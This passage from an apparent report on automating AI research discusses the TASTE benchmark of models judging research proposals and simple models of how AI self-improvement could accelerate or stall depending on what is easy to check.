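The researchers' first preferences matched those of colleagues 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, and counting only strongly confident ratings, agreement rose to 68 per cent. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one confident researcher rated one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' ratings agreed on those pairs 77 per cent of the time.

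Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, at 60 per cent, and the worst scored about 41 per cent. The test had only 92 pairs, so the top score could be luck. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would be a roughly 40 per cent chance that at least one reached 60 per cent. But Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it reasoned for longer, and by a similar amount when it rated proposals one at a time, which suggests some real ability.

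Baig and colleagues found that the scores of the other 18 models, released between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, were no further from 50 per cent than chance could explain. Models became much better at mathematics and programming over that period, so the ability to judge research does not seem to improve automatically with those skills.

Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

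TASTE measures agreement with researchers, not whether a study would succeed. The raters spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks for disagreeing. Carrying out the proposals and comparing the results would be a better test but would take far more resources.

A broader comparison supports the same conclusion as TASTE. In late 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77 per cent on science questions with a single answer and 25 per cent on open research tasks that another model graded, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. The research tasks were also meant to take hours, so they may have been harder for reasons unrelated to checking. Other factors clearly matter too, since OpenAI's agents succeeded least often on code to run and serve models, even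 though engineers can test that code.

### If AI improves only what is easy to check

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checks are cheap, such as making a trained model run faster. They expect it to help less with the design of new kinds of network, which may take large training runs to test. To show why this matters, they consider two necessary processes whose computing costs add up:

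1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, so 1/A = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and A is 1. AI then improves only the second process.

| Improvement in the second process | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from a further 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 10-fold | 0.55 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
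| 100-fold | 0.505 | 1.98 | 0.01% |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2 | None |

Even unlimited progress on one process only doubles overall efficiency. A self-improving loop would stall because an improvement makes the next AI system better only to the extent that it raises overall efficiency, and the last column shows that gain falling from half a per cent to almost nothing. Rapid early progress could therefore be a poor guide to later progress.

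As with Amdahl's law, the limit can rise. Here it would rise to 6 if people made the first process three times as efficient. AI could help indirectly by taking over the easily checked work, leaving people more time for the rest.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad ability, which is useful across the economy. Only narrow ability feeds back into the loop of AI improving AI, so AI's progress at improving algorithms might also accelerate without similar acceleration in most other work, such as that of doctors, managers and engineers.

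Their condition for broad ability to accelerate adds one term to the earlier condition for algorithms:

d + b × c + s > 1.

The sum d + b × c measures the strength of the loop, with b and c now referring to narrow ability. The new term, s, describes how the benefit to broad ability from better algorithms changes as the algorithms improve. If each improvement helps broad ability less than the last, s is negative and can cancel the acceleration.

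In the table, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes half as long as the last. The first doubling adds 10 points of broad ability. Each later doubling adds 40 per cent as much as the one before if transfer is weak, or 80 per cent as much if it is strong.

| Doubling | Time taken | Gain per month, weak transfer | Gain per month, strong transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 0.83 points | 0.83 points |
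| Second | 6 months | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Third | 3 months | 0.53 | 2.13 |

Here d + b × c is 2. With weak transfer, s is about −1.3, so the total is below 1 and broad progress slows even as algorithms improve faster. With strong transfer, s is about −0.3, and broad progress and algorithmic improvement both accelerate. Transfer could be weak because data on skills outside software is scarce.

The case for strong transfer, or spillover, starts with how much work is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues count programming and many parts of mathematics as easy to check, and think progress there could eventually spread to harder-to-check tasks. Many researchers expect this within AI development. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in 2025, and 17 described a path on which skill at programming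 grows into skill at AI research. These are opinions, and the interviews came before TASTE.

Test scores give some support to the idea that AI improves most where answers are easy to check. On the science benchmark that The Decoder describes, GPT-4o scored 12 per cent on questions with a single answer and under 1 per cent on open research tasks. GPT-5.2 was far better at both, but on the research tasks it did no better than GPT-5, an earlier model. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl likewise found, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, that the reasoning advances of 2025 were greatest in fields where answers are easy to verify.

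AI could also make laborious checks easier. It can translate a written proof into Lean, or divide a vague judgement about quality into yes-or-no questions that people can audit. This approach may work for judging a given research proposal, because researchers can build benchmarks for that task. *SoundnessBench* tested twelve leading models on 1,099 proposals that human reviewers had assessed, and found that the models were too optimistic about them. According to the survey, it will be harder to measure whether a system can come up with the right questions, or notice that a question is no longer worth answering.

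If trials are quick enough, a system may not need good judgement about which ideas to try. The agents of Chen, Wen and Kirchner could test a method in half an hour, and starting them from human researchers' ideas did not improve their results. Trying many ideas this way isn't practical when each one needs a full-scale training run. At three months each, 150 such runs would take over 37 years one after another, and running them all at once would take 150 times as many chips as a single run.
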